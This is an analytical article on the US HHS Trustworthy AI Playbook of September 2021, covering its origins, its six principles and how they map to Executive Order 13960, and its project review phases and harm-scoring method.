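# The HHS Trustworthy AI Playbook of September 2021

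## What the playbook is and why HHS wrote it

The *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook*, dated September 2021, is a 109-page guide to the responsible use of artificial intelligence inside the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department's Office of the Chief AI Officer wrote it for the leaders and project managers of HHS's divisions. The playbook condenses the nine principles of a presidential order into six and sets out questions and reviews for each stage of an AI project. Nobody at HHS had to follow it, and the office states near the front that it is not "a formal policy or standard" or an exhaustive guide to building AI systems.

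The office took its definition of "trustworthy AI" from the same order. The term means designing, developing, acquiring and using AI lawfully and in a way that fosters public trust while protecting privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and "American values". So it covers how an agency buys and uses a system as well as how the system performs.

### Two duties and a memorandum

HHS regulates the health industry, pays for health care, funds research and makes more grants than any other federal agency. Its operating divisions, which include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), run programs, and its staff divisions support the department's leadership. HHS staff use AI in their own work, and some divisions also regulate the AI that hospitals and companies use. One White House document covers agencies' use of AI, and another covers their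 regulation of it.

Executive Order 13960, which President Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2020, covers the government's own use of AI. It requires agencies to follow nine principles whenever they design, develop, acquire or use AI. They must also inventory their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones, update the inventory every year, and share it with other agencies and the public as far as practicable. HHS offered the playbook as its response to the first requirement and began a department-wide inventory to meet the second.

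The playbook presents the department's obligations under the order as advice to project teams. The order's principles set out what agencies "shall" do. In the playbook, the office "encouraged" divisions to check their existing AI systems against those principles and to read the guidance before starting new ones.

The other document is M-21-06, a memorandum of 17 November 2020 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how agencies should regulate AI outside government and how they can lower barriers to its development and adoption. OMB described four steps an agency can take short of regulating: run pilot programs, support voluntary standards, open up federal data and models, and inform the public about risks and benefits. This is a large subject for a department that oversees medical devices, but the playbook covers it only in a four-page chapter and an appendix listing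 statutes that might let HHS regulate AI.

### A strategy and a new office

HHS started planning an AI strategy in 2019. According to Nextgov's *HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate 'Artificial Intelligence Ambition'* (2021), officials held meetings and workshops through 2020 and kept hearing that the department needed a single strategy. The resulting seven-page document, HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021), set up an AI Council of division leaders and gave it four areas to work on: the workforce, research and innovation, shared tools, and ethical and trustworthy use. The playbook fulfills a promise HHS made under the last of these, to "translate federal directives outlined in Executive Order 13960" for its divisions.

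Becker's Hospital Review reported that Oki Mek, the department's first chief AI officer, released the strategy on LinkedIn on 24 January 2021. Trump had left office four days earlier, so HHS wrote the playbook under President Joe Biden in response to an order from Trump.

Mek had been a senior adviser to the department's chief information officer, Perryn Ashmore, who made the appointment. Ashmore told Nextgov (*HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, 2021) that Mek would produce the yearly inventory, sit on interagency bodies and review existing AI systems for consistency with the order. Accounts differ on when the job began. A biography of Mek hosted by Government Executive gives 14 December 2020, eleven days after Trump signed the order, while Federal News Network gives March 2021. The dates may differ because Mek had the title before the office existed, since FedScoop's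 *HHS launches AI website with 2022 priorities* described the office as ten months old in January 2022.

The practical case for guidance comes from Mek's exit interview with Federal News Network. HHS officials had counted more than 100 uses of AI across the department and did not know whether those uses complied with federal policy. "There was no clarity," Mek said, and "little oversight". Mek also said that many of the projects were stuck at the proof-of-concept stage.

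### What is in it

The office wanted the playbook to explain the order's principles, give guidance on applying them throughout an AI project, collect federal and outside resources in one place, and provide a framework for future HHS policies. The last objective is the most ambitious because it would make the playbook a draft of later rules.

The playbook has two intended audiences. Agency leaders were to use it to write policies for their own divisions and to judge the risks of new AI investments. Program and project managers were to write the principles into a system's business requirements, brief their teams before building began, and watch for problems throughout. The office acknowledged that the people who use AI systems also need to understand the principles, but it did not write mainly for them.

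To persuade these readers, the office describes four kinds of risk and gives an example of each:

- Strategy and reputation: a model uses past health spending as a stand-in for health need. Black patients tend to spend less than White patients with the same level of need, so the model may perpetuate biases that affect their access to care, and they may lose trust in the health care community.
- Cyber and privacy: attackers compromise a poorly secured model that uses protected health information, meaning health information that someone could link to an identifiable person. The people concerned suffer emotional and financial harm.
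- Legal and regulatory: a system for distributing benefits discriminates against a legally protected group because of biased data, and the agency faces legal consequences.
- Operations: a call center bot gives grant recipients inconsistent answers about compliance, which confuses them and creates extra work for officials.

Each heading names something the agency could lose. Unequal access to care, arguably the gravest harm on the list, falls under reputation. Grouping harms this way may have been a sensible way to get the attention of managers with budgets, but it is an odd way for a health department to rank them.

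The playbook has five chapters. The first is the introduction, the second explains what AI is, and the third sets out the six principles. The fourth, which is 44 pages long, covers AI projects inside HHS and includes the reviews for each stage of a project. The fifth is a short chapter on AI outside government. The appendices add 37 pages of background, templates, scoring tables, statutes and references.

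Eleven people from seven divisions helped develop and review the playbook. They came from the FDA, CMS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Administration for Children and Families, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, and the Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog. None came from the National Institutes of Health, even though HHS had singled out that division's AI research in its January strategy.

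### What counts as AI

A manager first had to work out whether the principles applied at all. For this the office adapted the definition in a defense law of August 2018 (the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019), the same one that Executive Order 13960 relies on, into five considerations. A system may be AI if it:

- performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or learns from experience and improves with data;
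- solves tasks that call for human-like perception, thinking, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- thinks or acts like a human, for instance through a neural network;
- relies on a set of techniques, such as machine learning, to approximate a cognitive task;
- acts rationally, as a software agent or a robot, to achieve goals.

The office calls these a guide and "not all-encompassing". It does not say how many of them a system has to meet. If one is enough, the second could take in a good deal of ordinary software, since plenty of programs plan or communicate in some sense. The January strategy had used yet another definition, based on tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". The playbook does rule out one technology by name. Blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, is not AI, the office explains, because it relies on a network of devices and not on cognitive or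 learned tasks. (Mek had earlier worked on an HHS blockchain project, which may be why the question came up.)

The distinction between AI methods, AI solutions and AI use cases is more useful in practice. Speech recognition is a method. A call center bot that combines speech recognition with software for understanding and producing language is a solution. The same bot answering questions about benefit claims is a use case. Things can go wrong at any of these levels, and the office uses the bot to show how. The speech recognition may fail for non-native speakers or people who are hard of hearing. The bot may have learned from historical data that a new law has made out of date. Or the agency may have brought in the bot to reduce the number of claims it pays, which would be an ethical problem even if every component worked perfectly, and testing only the software would not reveal it.

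### What Mek had wanted

In January 2021 Mek told Nextgov that the AI office would produce "a standard trustworthy AI framework" to comply with the presidential orders. By the summer the plan sounded broader and more practical. In GovCIO's *HHS AI Chief Calls for Collaboration in Strategy Execution*, Mek spoke of a playbook for the health sector and named collecting and preparing data as the two biggest obstacles in AI. At an event on 29 July 2021, covered in GovCIO's *HHS Developing Playbook to Overcome Artificial Intelligence Adoption Challenges*, Mek said the playbook would include help with obtaining data, advice on cleaning it, clear definitions, guidelines on privacy law and IT security policies, and a capability maturity model, a scale for rating how far an organization has progressed.

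The playbook, dated about two months later, is closer to the January plan. It includes definitions, but the office listed AI and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine steps) together under "intelligent automation", although Mek had wanted to explain how they differ. The playbook covers security in detail. It also lists the privacy assessments and public notices for teams to complete, but the office mostly tells teams to identify the applicable privacy laws themselves. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, which Mek had mentioned in July, appears only in the appendices.

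The playbook has very little on obtaining data. Most of its guidance is for teams that already have a dataset and need to check its quality, clean it and protect it. A team that wants sensitive data is told to justify the request and get approval under its own division's policies. Mek had put the problem of obtaining data first, and in the exit interview with Federal News Network, Mek still called data "a major hurdle". Mek also described an unfinished plan to require a data dictionary for every system seeking security approval, so that staff could find out what data existed and whom to ask for it.

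The maturity model is missing from the playbook. "You can't manage something you can't measure," Mek had said in July, according to GovCIO. The playbook's measures, which include a cost-benefit template, a score for the harm a system could do and a list of accuracy statistics, apply only to individual projects. HHS couldn't use them to tell whether a division was getting better at trustworthy AI, or whether the playbook had helped.

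### Release, and the 85% figure

The playbook's cover is dated September 2021, but the public seems to have first seen it about four months later. The executive summary of HHS's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021), a shorter companion with the same date, directs readers to the office's intranet site for the full version. HHS released the playbook publicly when it launched its AI website, which FedScoop reported happened on a Monday. That was probably 10 January 2022, because Melissa Harris (2022) reported both events in GovCIO's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website* on Tuesday 11 January. Harris describes worked examples that appear only in the full version, which suggests that the whole document was public by then.

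In a social media post announcing the launch, which GovCIO quotes, Mek wrote that "many studies have shown that about 85% of AI projects fail" and that the playbook "will help increase the success rates". FedScoop reversed the statistic, reporting a success rate of around 85%. The 85% figure is not in the playbook, and Mek named no study.

The 85% figure almost certainly comes from a press release of 13 February 2018, in which the research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. Federal News Network connects the figure to Gartner in its article on Mek, and Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces the popular "85% fail" line to the same prediction, though it acknowledges that nobody can be certain of the source. Gartner had not counted failed projects, and there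 were few to count because only 4% of chief information officers in the survey behind the release had put AI into use. A project can also produce some biased results without failing in the sense Mek meant.

When Gartner surveyed how projects turned out, the numbers were less dramatic. Gartner (2022) found that on average 54% of AI projects got from pilot to production, against 53% in its 2019 survey. Gartner (2026) asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations, who reported that 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. Neither survey was about federal health agencies, so neither gives a failure rate for HHS before or after the playbook. The original forecast fits the playbook better than Mek's version of it, because the first of the six principles is about biased data and badly chosen targets.

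## The six principles and how they fit the executive order

The playbook's third chapter sets out the six principles. For each one, HHS gives a short definition, four groups of questions and three examples, mostly from health care or public benefits. Several principles overlap, and readers are most likely to confuse fairness with reliability, transparency with accountability, and security with privacy.

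### What each principle means

Under the fair/impartial principle, AI applications should include "checks from internal and external stakeholders" to help ensure that a system treats all participants equitably. The principle describes a procedure but does not define equitable treatment. The appendix lists 17 statistical measures of bias and performance across groups, and teams choose among them according to context.

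Under the robust/reliable principle, AI systems should "have the ability to learn from humans and other systems", and their outputs should be accurate, reliable and consistent with the original design. Fairness and reliability both call for training data that represents the people concerned, but a model that works well on average can still be unfair if it works badly for one group. In one of the office's examples, the developers of a cancer detection tool fail to run the fairness test they had chosen, and the tool is then less likely to flag cancer correctly in Pacific Islanders. Its overall accuracy might still be high. In the office's example of unreliability, nobody monitors a precision medicine tool, the model gets worse as the underlying data changes, and any patient could be misdiagnosed.

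The transparent/explainable principle holds that "all relevant individuals" should understand how AI uses their data and makes decisions. Algorithms, attributes and correlations "should be open to inspection". For example, a tool that flags child support cases should make clear to staff why it flagged each one. The responsible/accountable principle calls for policies on governance and on who is responsible for every aspect of a system, from its initiation to its decommissioning. If an AI medical device misses macular degeneration and the patient later develops vision problems, someone must be responsible for responding, even if the error can be explained. The two principles overlap a little, since the office asks teams, under accountability, whether they can retrace how a system reached a decision, which sounds a lot like explainability.

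The safe/secure principle calls for protecting AI systems from risks, including cyber risks, that could cause physical or digital harm. Under the privacy principle, data should not be used beyond its "intended and stated use", and the data's owner or steward should have approved that use. A hacker who steals records from a system that reads handwritten medical notes violates both principles. Privacy can also be violated without a break-in. The office describes a research organization that tracks symptoms of Parkinson's disease through mobile technology. Even if the data is secure, a team needs the patients' consent before using it for a model that gives users tailored recommendations.

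"Safe" gets much less attention than "secure". All three examples under that heading are about hackers, malware or vendors' security controls. The playbook discusses misdiagnosis, the more obvious physical danger for a health department, under reliability.

### Where the six came from

The office writes that the playbook "consolidates the EO [executive order] principles into six TAI [trustworthy AI] principles." However, the page that introduces the six principles cites a different source, the consulting firm Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework. Deloitte's Beena Ammanath (2019) described the framework's six parts in *Trust at the center* in December 2019, almost a year before Trump signed the order.

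HHS's wording is very close to Ammanath's. Ammanath calls for "internal and external checks to ensure equitable application across all participants", and HHS changed only a few words. Both also include the clause about learning "from humans and other systems". The same six labels appear in two later Deloitte documents, *Developing and deploying trustworthy AI in Government* (2021) and *Trustworthy AI—on a + note*, which shows them in a diagram that links to the web address HHS cites.

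HHS almost certainly took an existing corporate framework of six principles and sorted the order's nine into it, rather than condensing the nine into six. In adapting the framework, HHS softened "must" to "should" in the definitions of fairness and reliability, extended accountability from outputs that "go wrong" to the whole life of a system, and added the approval of a data owner or steward to the definition of privacy.

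The citation does not prove that Deloitte wrote the playbook or that HHS paid for the framework. HHS also cites IBM, Google and the Government Accountability Office. Deloitte's paper for government mentions HHS only as an agency that had created a chief AI officer post.

Borrowing the framework probably explains some of the misfits below, though it was not wrong in itself. Ammanath was writing for boards and executives who worried about lost revenue, fines and customers' trust, and a company has little use for a principle about the Constitution. Deloitte's diagram has labels for "AI governance" and "regulatory compliance" in addition to the six principles. HHS's diagram has neither, although the order's principle on lawfulness would have fit naturally under regulatory compliance.

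### The order's nine principles

The order is still in use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites it as one of the bases for agencies' reports on their AI. The Federal Register (2020) prints the order's nine principles, which in short are:

1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values: agencies comply with the Constitution and all other applicable laws and policies, including those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
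2. Purposeful and performance-driven: agencies look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", and whose risks they can assess and manage.
3. Accurate, reliable and effective: agencies apply AI in ways consistent with the uses for which its developers trained it.
4. Safe, secure and resilient: applications withstand systematic vulnerabilities, manipulation by adversaries and other malicious exploitation.
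5. Understandable: subject experts, users and others, as appropriate, can sufficiently understand a system's operations and outcomes.
6. Responsible and traceable: agencies assign clear human roles, use AI for its intended purpose, and document its design, inputs and outputs as far as practicable.
7. Regularly monitored: agencies test AI against these principles and keep ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that depart from their intended use or from the order.
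8. Transparent: agencies disclose relevant information about their use of AI to Congress, the public and others, within legal and practical limits.
9. Accountable: agencies enforce safeguards, audit and document compliance with them, and train the staff responsible for AI.

HHS matched its six principles to these nine and to the ten in OMB's M-21-06:

| Executive Order 13960 | HHS principle | M-21-06 |
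|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Fair/impartial | 7. Fairness and non-discrimination |
| 5. Understandable; 8. Transparent | Transparent/explainable | 2. Public participation; 8. Disclosure and transparency |
| 6. Responsible and traceable; 7. Regularly monitored; 9. Accountable | Responsible/accountable | 5. Benefits and costs |
| 4. Safe, secure and resilient | Safe/secure | 4. Risk assessment and management; 9. Safety and security |
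| 4. Safe, secure and resilient | Privacy | 9. Safety and security |
| 2. Purposeful and performance-driven; 3. Accurate, reliable and effective | Robust/reliable | 3. Scientific integrity and information quality |

HHS called M-21-06's other three principles (public trust, flexibility and interagency coordination) "cross-cutting" and did not assign them to a row.

### Where the match is poor

The playbook wrongly matches privacy with the executive order's principle on safety and security. That principle does not mention privacy, which the order names under lawfulness and again as a limit on transparency. Keeping data secure is only part of privacy, as the Parkinson's example shows. HHS's own definition of privacy is better than its mapping because it forbids using data for an unstated purpose, even when the data is perfectly secure.

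Matching lawfulness to fairness is a bigger problem, because fairness is only one thing the law requires. A benefits system that wrongly rejected every applicant would be impartial but illegal. The office's checklists help somewhat, because reviewers ask under fairness whether a model meets applicable legal standards in general. But when a team first looks for applicable laws, the office points it to those on bias and discrimination and, a stage later, to those on privacy. A team could reach a review without having looked for other laws, such as the rules on who may decide a benefits claim.

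HHS places the order's test of benefits against risks under reliability, even though its definition of reliability does not mention benefits and a reliable system may still not be worth using. It places M-21-06's principle on benefits and costs under accountability, so two closely related ideas are in different rows. In practice, the office has leaders weigh benefits and risks in a business case review before a project gets funding. They consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks and justify the investment, whereas the order requires the benefits to outweigh the risks "significantly."

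HHS placed the order's monitoring principle, which includes the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, under accountability. Its instructions for retiring a system are under reliability, and they apply when performance shows that the system is no longer relevant or cost-effective. Under the order, which is broader, an accurate and cost-effective system should also be open to deactivation if it discriminates. The yearly review covers much of this gap, since reviewers can pause or retire a model whose risks outweigh its benefits.

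Even with a yearly review, an agency needs to be able to stop a system quickly. The office seems to have understood this, because one of its examples is a system that emails out confidential data while officials struggle to take it offline. Yet one level of human supervision in the appendix gives the AI full control with no human override, which is hard to reconcile with the order. The order also gave agencies 120 days after completing an inventory to plan how to fix or retire any AI that did not comply. HHS left this out of its summary of the order's requirements.

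The M-21-06 column has a different weakness. The memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), puts government use of AI "outside the scope", and its principles are about regulating AI outside government. "Public participation" means letting the public comment on proposed regulations, but HHS matched it to a principle about explaining systems to the people they affect. "Benefits and costs" refers to the benefits and costs of regulating. "Flexibility" means avoiding mandates on companies that would harm innovation, and a manager running a project inside HHS does not impose such mandates.

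The two documents also treat risk differently. Vought warned regulators against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard" and told them they need not mitigate every foreseeable risk. The order directs agencies to seek uses of AI whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks. The table makes regulating other people's AI and managing the government's own look like the same task, though a government can reasonably be more careful with its own systems.

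### The case for six

The best argument for the shorter list is that the order's nine principles are repetitive and underemphasize some important things. Three of them (responsible and traceable, regularly monitored, accountable) are largely about who is in charge and whether anyone is checking, so a busy manager loses little when HHS merges them.

HHS also made fairness and privacy more prominent, giving each its own heading, questions and examples in the playbook. The order mentions privacy and civil rights only in passing and does not contain the words "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination". The playbook's headings also help a manager work out whom to call, which would be harder with the order's "purposeful and performance-driven" principle. The office suggests civil rights staff and lawyers for fairness, security officers for security and a division's senior privacy official for privacy.

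Applying the same six terms to the department's use and regulation of AI also has some value. An official at a division that does both can ask about fairness in either role, as long as they remember that the answers may differ.

The appendix reprints all nine of the executive order's principles, so readers of the whole document can find what the six leave out. But short lists are more widely read and reused than appendices, and a division that based its policy on the six definitions alone would have nothing on lawfulness in general or on whether a system is worth having. HHS could have avoided most of this problem by adding a seventh principle, "lawful and worthwhile".

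### Spending as a stand-in for need

The playbook's example of past spending as a measure of health need reflects a real case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They compared its risk scores with the medical records of roughly 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted future costs and less was spent on Black patients with the same level of illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

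The case is a hard test of the principles because the algorithm served its stated purpose. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm could have passed a reliability check. It might also have met HHS's one-sentence definition of fairness, since it applied the same rule to everybody.

The questions under fairness are better, and those about the target variable, the quantity a model predicts, are probably the most useful advice in the chapter. The office asks whether this variable is "a faithful translation of the business objectives" and whether it correlates with protected characteristics. HHS cites a 2021 guide to algorithmic bias by Obermeyer and others for this advice, and returns to the point with new examples. One is a medical triage tool that predicts the use of resources, which varies by race and insurance among equally ill patients.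 Another is a scheduling tool that predicts missed appointments, which result partly from unequal barriers to care.

The statistical measures in the appendix are less help here. Many of them compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so they are only as reliable as those outcomes. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who has trouble getting to a doctor, costs $6,000. A model that flags everyone above $8,000 flags only the first patient. If "high cost" is the recorded outcome, the model has made no mistake, and its false negative rate is zero for both patients' groups. The error appears only when someone measures illness directly. A team therefore has to decide what the model should predict before it runs the tests.

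### A model that does not learn

Read literally, HHS's reliability principle requires AI systems to be able to learn. Many useful models are fixed, meaning developers train and test them, then leave them unchanged until the next version. The playbook's own definition of AI makes learning optional, so a fixed model can qualify as AI but fall short of the principle. The executive order doesn't require learning. It says agencies should use a system for the purposes it was trained for, which may well be easier with a fixed model.

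A system that keeps learning after its approval may also stop being "consistent with the original design", which the same sentence of the definition requires. Ammanath had acknowledged that the ability to get smarter "creates new levels of potential risk". When Deloitte (2020) announced the framework that August, it had replaced the learning requirement in the reliability entry with a requirement that AI be as robust and reliable as the systems and people it works alongside. HHS published the older wording a year later.

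Read charitably, the principle means that the people running a model should be able to update it. One of the office's examples supports this reading, with a team retraining a model of brain deterioration after new research comes out. The University of California, San Francisco, seems to have read the principle the same way. Its *Short summary of Trustworthy AI Principles* (2024), which gives the playbook as its source, leaves out the ability to learn and asks instead, as HHS should have, that systems "be monitored and updated to reduce errors".

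### Tradeoffs without a rule

The office warns that the principles can conflict. Detailed explanations of a model may help attackers. Protecting privacy may mean withholding data that other scientists need to replicate a result. The conflicts it discusses most often are between accuracy and explainability and between accuracy and fairness.

On explainability, HHS says that models that are easier to interpret "tend to have less predictive power". It illustrates this with a diagram it credits to a presentation by David Gunning of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. As Deloitte points out, DARPA's program aimed to produce models that were more explainable and still highly accurate, so DARPA did not regard the tradeoff as fixed.

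Some researchers doubt that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability in many cases. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that the tradeoff is necessary and reprinted a similar DARPA chart as a "fictional depiction". She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when data comes in well-structured, meaningful categories. A lot of health and benefits data is arguably like this, although images and free text are harder. The office already tells teams to benchmark their models against alternatives, so a team could check by including a simple model that people can read.

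The closest the playbook comes to a rule is saying that an organization "may choose" to put accuracy first when a public-facing system directly affects people's health, for instance by making diagnoses. It says accuracy may matter less for an internal administrative tool. This is partly right, since a patient would usually prefer a correct diagnosis to a well-explained wrong one. But patients and doctors also most need an explanation when the stakes are high, if only to spot wrong answers. The playbook's own example under transparency is a system that matches patients to clinical trials, and it says the organization must be able to explain the decision to patients, providers and researchers.

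Whether accuracy and fairness conflict also depends on what a team measures. If the target is spending, a model will look less accurate when it sends more patients who are sick but have low costs to extra care. The same change may make the model both fairer and more accurate if the target is illness. Accuracy and fairness can still conflict, for instance when a team reduces errors for one group by accepting more errors for another. In those cases, the office asks the team to document and justify any decision to give up accuracy for fairness or to accept some bias.

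Neither HHS nor the order ranks the principles, and a fixed ranking might work badly across a department that runs both chatbots and diagnostic tools. A minimum standard would have been more practical, such as a limit on how much worse a model may perform for any one group. Legality is the one requirement a team can't compromise on. The playbook does some harm by placing lawfulness under fairness, because it presents fairness throughout as something to balance against accuracy. The review at the end of the design stage does cover whether tradeoffs are "aligned with regulatory standards". If a tradeoff is legal, reviewers decide for themselves how much bias or opacity is justified.

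## What a project team was asked to do

An AI project undergoes a review in each of its four phases. HHS illustrates the second phase with an imaginary agency that receives thousands of handwritten medical documents and decides to build software that reads them, flags anomalies and notifies an official. HHS uses other examples for the later phases, but its general instructions are detailed enough to follow the document-reading software from proposal to retirement.

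| Phase | Main documents | Review | If reviewers decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation and concept | Cost-benefit analysis, preliminary privacy assessment, forecast of the adverse impact level | Business case | Hold or abandon the project |
| Research and design | Design documentation, security plan, refined privacy assessment, inventory entry | Initial risk | Redesign, hold or discard the model |
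| Develop, train and deploy | Test plan and results, record of code changes, final privacy assessment, authority to operate | Risk validation | Hold or retire the model |
| Operate and maintain | Change log, incident records, performance reports | Routine, at least once a year | Pause or retire the model |

Reviewers can also approve a project outright or approve it with conditions. At the first three reviews, a team approved with conditions must make changes before it moves on. By the yearly review, the system is already in use, and HHS sets no deadline for the changes.

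The playbook's four phases group together the ten in an older HHS document, the *Enterprise Performance Life Cycle Framework*. HHS's *Policy for Information Technology Enterprise Performance* requires every IT project in the department to follow that framework, and governance boards decide whether a project may advance. The agency therefore had to complete the ordinary project reviews but could skip the questions about AI. The playbook leaves those questions to "leaders" and does not say that these leaders must be independent of the project. The executive summary also leaves out the checklists, so a manager who read only the summary would not have seen them.

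### Making the case

The agency starts by filling in a cost-benefit template, in which it describes the problem and who bears the cost, explains why AI would be better than the alternatives, and puts dollar values on the main benefits and costs. For the document reader, the main benefit is saved staff time. The harm to a patient whose record the software misreads is harder to price, and HHS tells leaders to weigh the template alongside a separate risk analysis.

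The team also looks for applicable laws, asks who will use or be affected by the system, and writes a preliminary privacy impact assessment, which explains what sensitive data the system will use and why. HHS asks whether the team will have more than one data scientist, so that somebody can check the code.

The hardest task at this stage is probably deciding what counts as an anomaly. It could be a missing signature, an implausible dose or a sign of fraud, and each would need different training data and a different official to handle it. HHS tells the agency to find a target variable that is a reliable proxy for what it wants to detect, but doesn't name one for this system.

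At the business case review, leaders ask whether AI is the best approach, whether the agency has looked at approaches without AI, and whether its division already has a system that would meet the need. For example, an agency with too much handwriting to read might be better off with an online form.

### Build, buy or a hybrid

The agency in the example builds its own system. This lets it control how the team trains and tests the model, and change the model later, but it needs experienced data scientists and more time for design. If it bought a finished product instead, it would get a vendor's pre-trained model with little customization, and might not know what data the vendor used or how it tested the model. In a hybrid, the agency customizes a vendor's model and builds some parts itself. It can inspect its own parts, but may not see all of the vendor's training data or the model's parameters,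 which are the values it learned in training. A hybrid would probably suit the document reader best, since many agencies need software that reads handwriting but few need the same definition of an anomaly.

Before signing a contract, a buyer has to settle what it will be able to inspect. HHS recommends terms that give the agency access to data, design documentation and test results. It cites the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) from GAO, Congress's audit agency. That framework goes further and calls for access to "data, models, and parameters". Vendors would find HHS's terms easier to accept, but an agency that has only the vendor's test results can't tell what the vendor failed to test.

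HHS partly makes up for this by advising buyers to do their own validation testing. The agency could run a sample of its own documents through the product and compare error rates across patient groups, which requires no access to the model's internals. GAO also recommends this comparison.

### Designing the document reader

In the second phase the team lists the steps the system will take: digitize the handwriting, interpret the data, detect anomalies and notify officials. It records where the medical records came from and checks them for duplicates, blank fields, legibility and balance between groups of patients. It plans how to anonymize and encrypt the records, and considers how an attacker might steal them or insert false ones into the training data. It then gets approval to use sensitive data, prepares to apply for an authority to operate, and adds the system to the division's use case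 inventory.

The agency also names a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor, a federal employee, is responsible for the system's compliance, decides who does what, answers inquiries and oversees access. The custodian, who may be a contractor, runs the system day to day, monitors its data and output, and oversees any retraining. HHS gives the example of a diabetes tool with neither, where a user who notices a problem with its recommendations has nobody to report it to.

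The document reader gets a digital identity too. This is a record in the agency's identity system, like an employee's, that shows which software is acting and who is responsible for it. The team should give the document reader only the access it needs.

Reviewers then hold the initial risk review, where they set the requirements for testing. The review in the next phase checks whether the model met them. This order makes sense because it settles what counts as a pass before the team sees any results.

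### Scoring the harm a system could do

Whether a system needs a digital identity depends on its adverse impact level. HHS took the method from the Federal CISO Council and GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021). The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, wrote that guide with a group of federal identity and security officials. A "digital worker" is software that does a task much as a person would and makes some decisions on its own. The team scores it on six factors and adds up the points:

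| Factor | Points | Document reader |
|---|---|---|
| Human attendance | Attended 0; unattended 10 | 0 |
| Most sensitive data | Public 0; internal, with no personally identifiable or health information 5; personally identifiable or protected health information 55; critical data, or very high volumes of agency data 90 | 55 |
| Network access | None 0; internal or external 5; both 10 | 5 |
| Effect of the output | Routine internal work 5; routine outside work or public reporting 25; critical operations, health or safety 90 | 5 |
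| System accounts | None 0; standard 10; one administrator account 35; several 40 | 10 |
| Acting on its own insights | Takes no action 0; acts after human review 5; acts without review 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **80** |

A total of 0 to 35 is low, 36 to 55 moderate, 56 to 90 high, and 91 or more critical. HHS rates the document reader "high" without showing a sum, so the right-hand column only illustrates how a team might reach that rating. If the agency ran the same software unattended and connected it to both internal and external networks, the total would be 95, which is critical.

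Any system that uses protected health information scores at least 60, because the data adds 55 points and the lowest score for output is 5. The Federal CISO Council and GSA intended this, and call such data a "trigger" for a rating of at least high. But personally identifiable information also adds 55 points, so a tool that sorts a mailing list of names and home addresses would be in the same band as the document reader. The department holds so much personal data that the score does little to help leaders see which systems deserve the most attention.

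The result also depends heavily on how a team judges the output. Flagging documents looks like routine internal work, worth 5 points. If a missed anomaly could affect a patient's treatment, the output arguably concerns health, which is worth 90 points and raises the total to 165. HHS tells teams to score "the most likely scenario", whereas the original guide bases the output factor on the worst case. For a health department, the worst case seems the better test.

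A more basic objection is that the score measures access and autonomy but not bias. A version of the document reader that works equally well for everyone would score 80, and so would one that makes three times as many errors on records from clinics that serve immigrants. The original guide was meant to help agencies manage software identities, and it covers ethics only where ethics affects that work.

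HHS fills most of this gap with its review checklists. At the initial risk review, reviewers ask whether the team has checked the data for bias and chosen ways to measure it. At risk validation they ask about bias in the training data, the model and its outcomes, and at the yearly review they ask whether the checks have continued. The original guide has the sponsors and custodians of critical systems reaffirm their responsibility every six months, and it calls for bias reviews of those systems just as often. HHS copied only the first of these schedules, so its reviewers might ask about bias in a critical system only once a year.

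GAO describes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian government agencies must complete before they put any automated decision system into production. HHS could have used something similar to judge the effects on people, and kept GSA's score for deciding on logins.

### Testing the system

In the third phase the team cleans the data, trains the model and tests it. If a team building a system to read handwriting throws out every page that is hard to read, the model may look accurate in testing and then fail on real documents. To guard against this kind of problem, HHS tells teams to check after cleaning that the dataset is still large and representative enough.

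The team also simulates attacks, scans for vulnerabilities, and obtains the authority to operate. It finishes the privacy assessment, which the division's senior privacy official has to approve. For systems rated high or critical, HHS "strongly" recommends that separate testers verify the model's performance, but doesn't insist on it. (The department's later AI strategy includes independent review for high-impact AI, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Rolls Out Department-Wide AI Strategy*.)

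HHS illustrates this phase with software that flags possible fraud in medical bills for an official to investigate. Its sample criteria for passing require the model to catch more than 90% of fraud and flag fewer than 10% of honest claims. A model could meet both criteria and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags.

HHS gives no fraud rate, but suppose that 1% of a million claims are fraudulent. A model that performs exactly at those limits would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and also flag 99,000 of the 990,000 honest ones. Only about 8% of the 108,000 flagged claims would be fraudulent.

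The model might still be useful, since investigators could find 90% of the fraud by checking about 11% of the claims. But the program in the example pays for care for underserved populations, and 99,000 honest claims would come under suspicion. For half of the flags to be right, the model could flag at most about 0.9% of honest claims.

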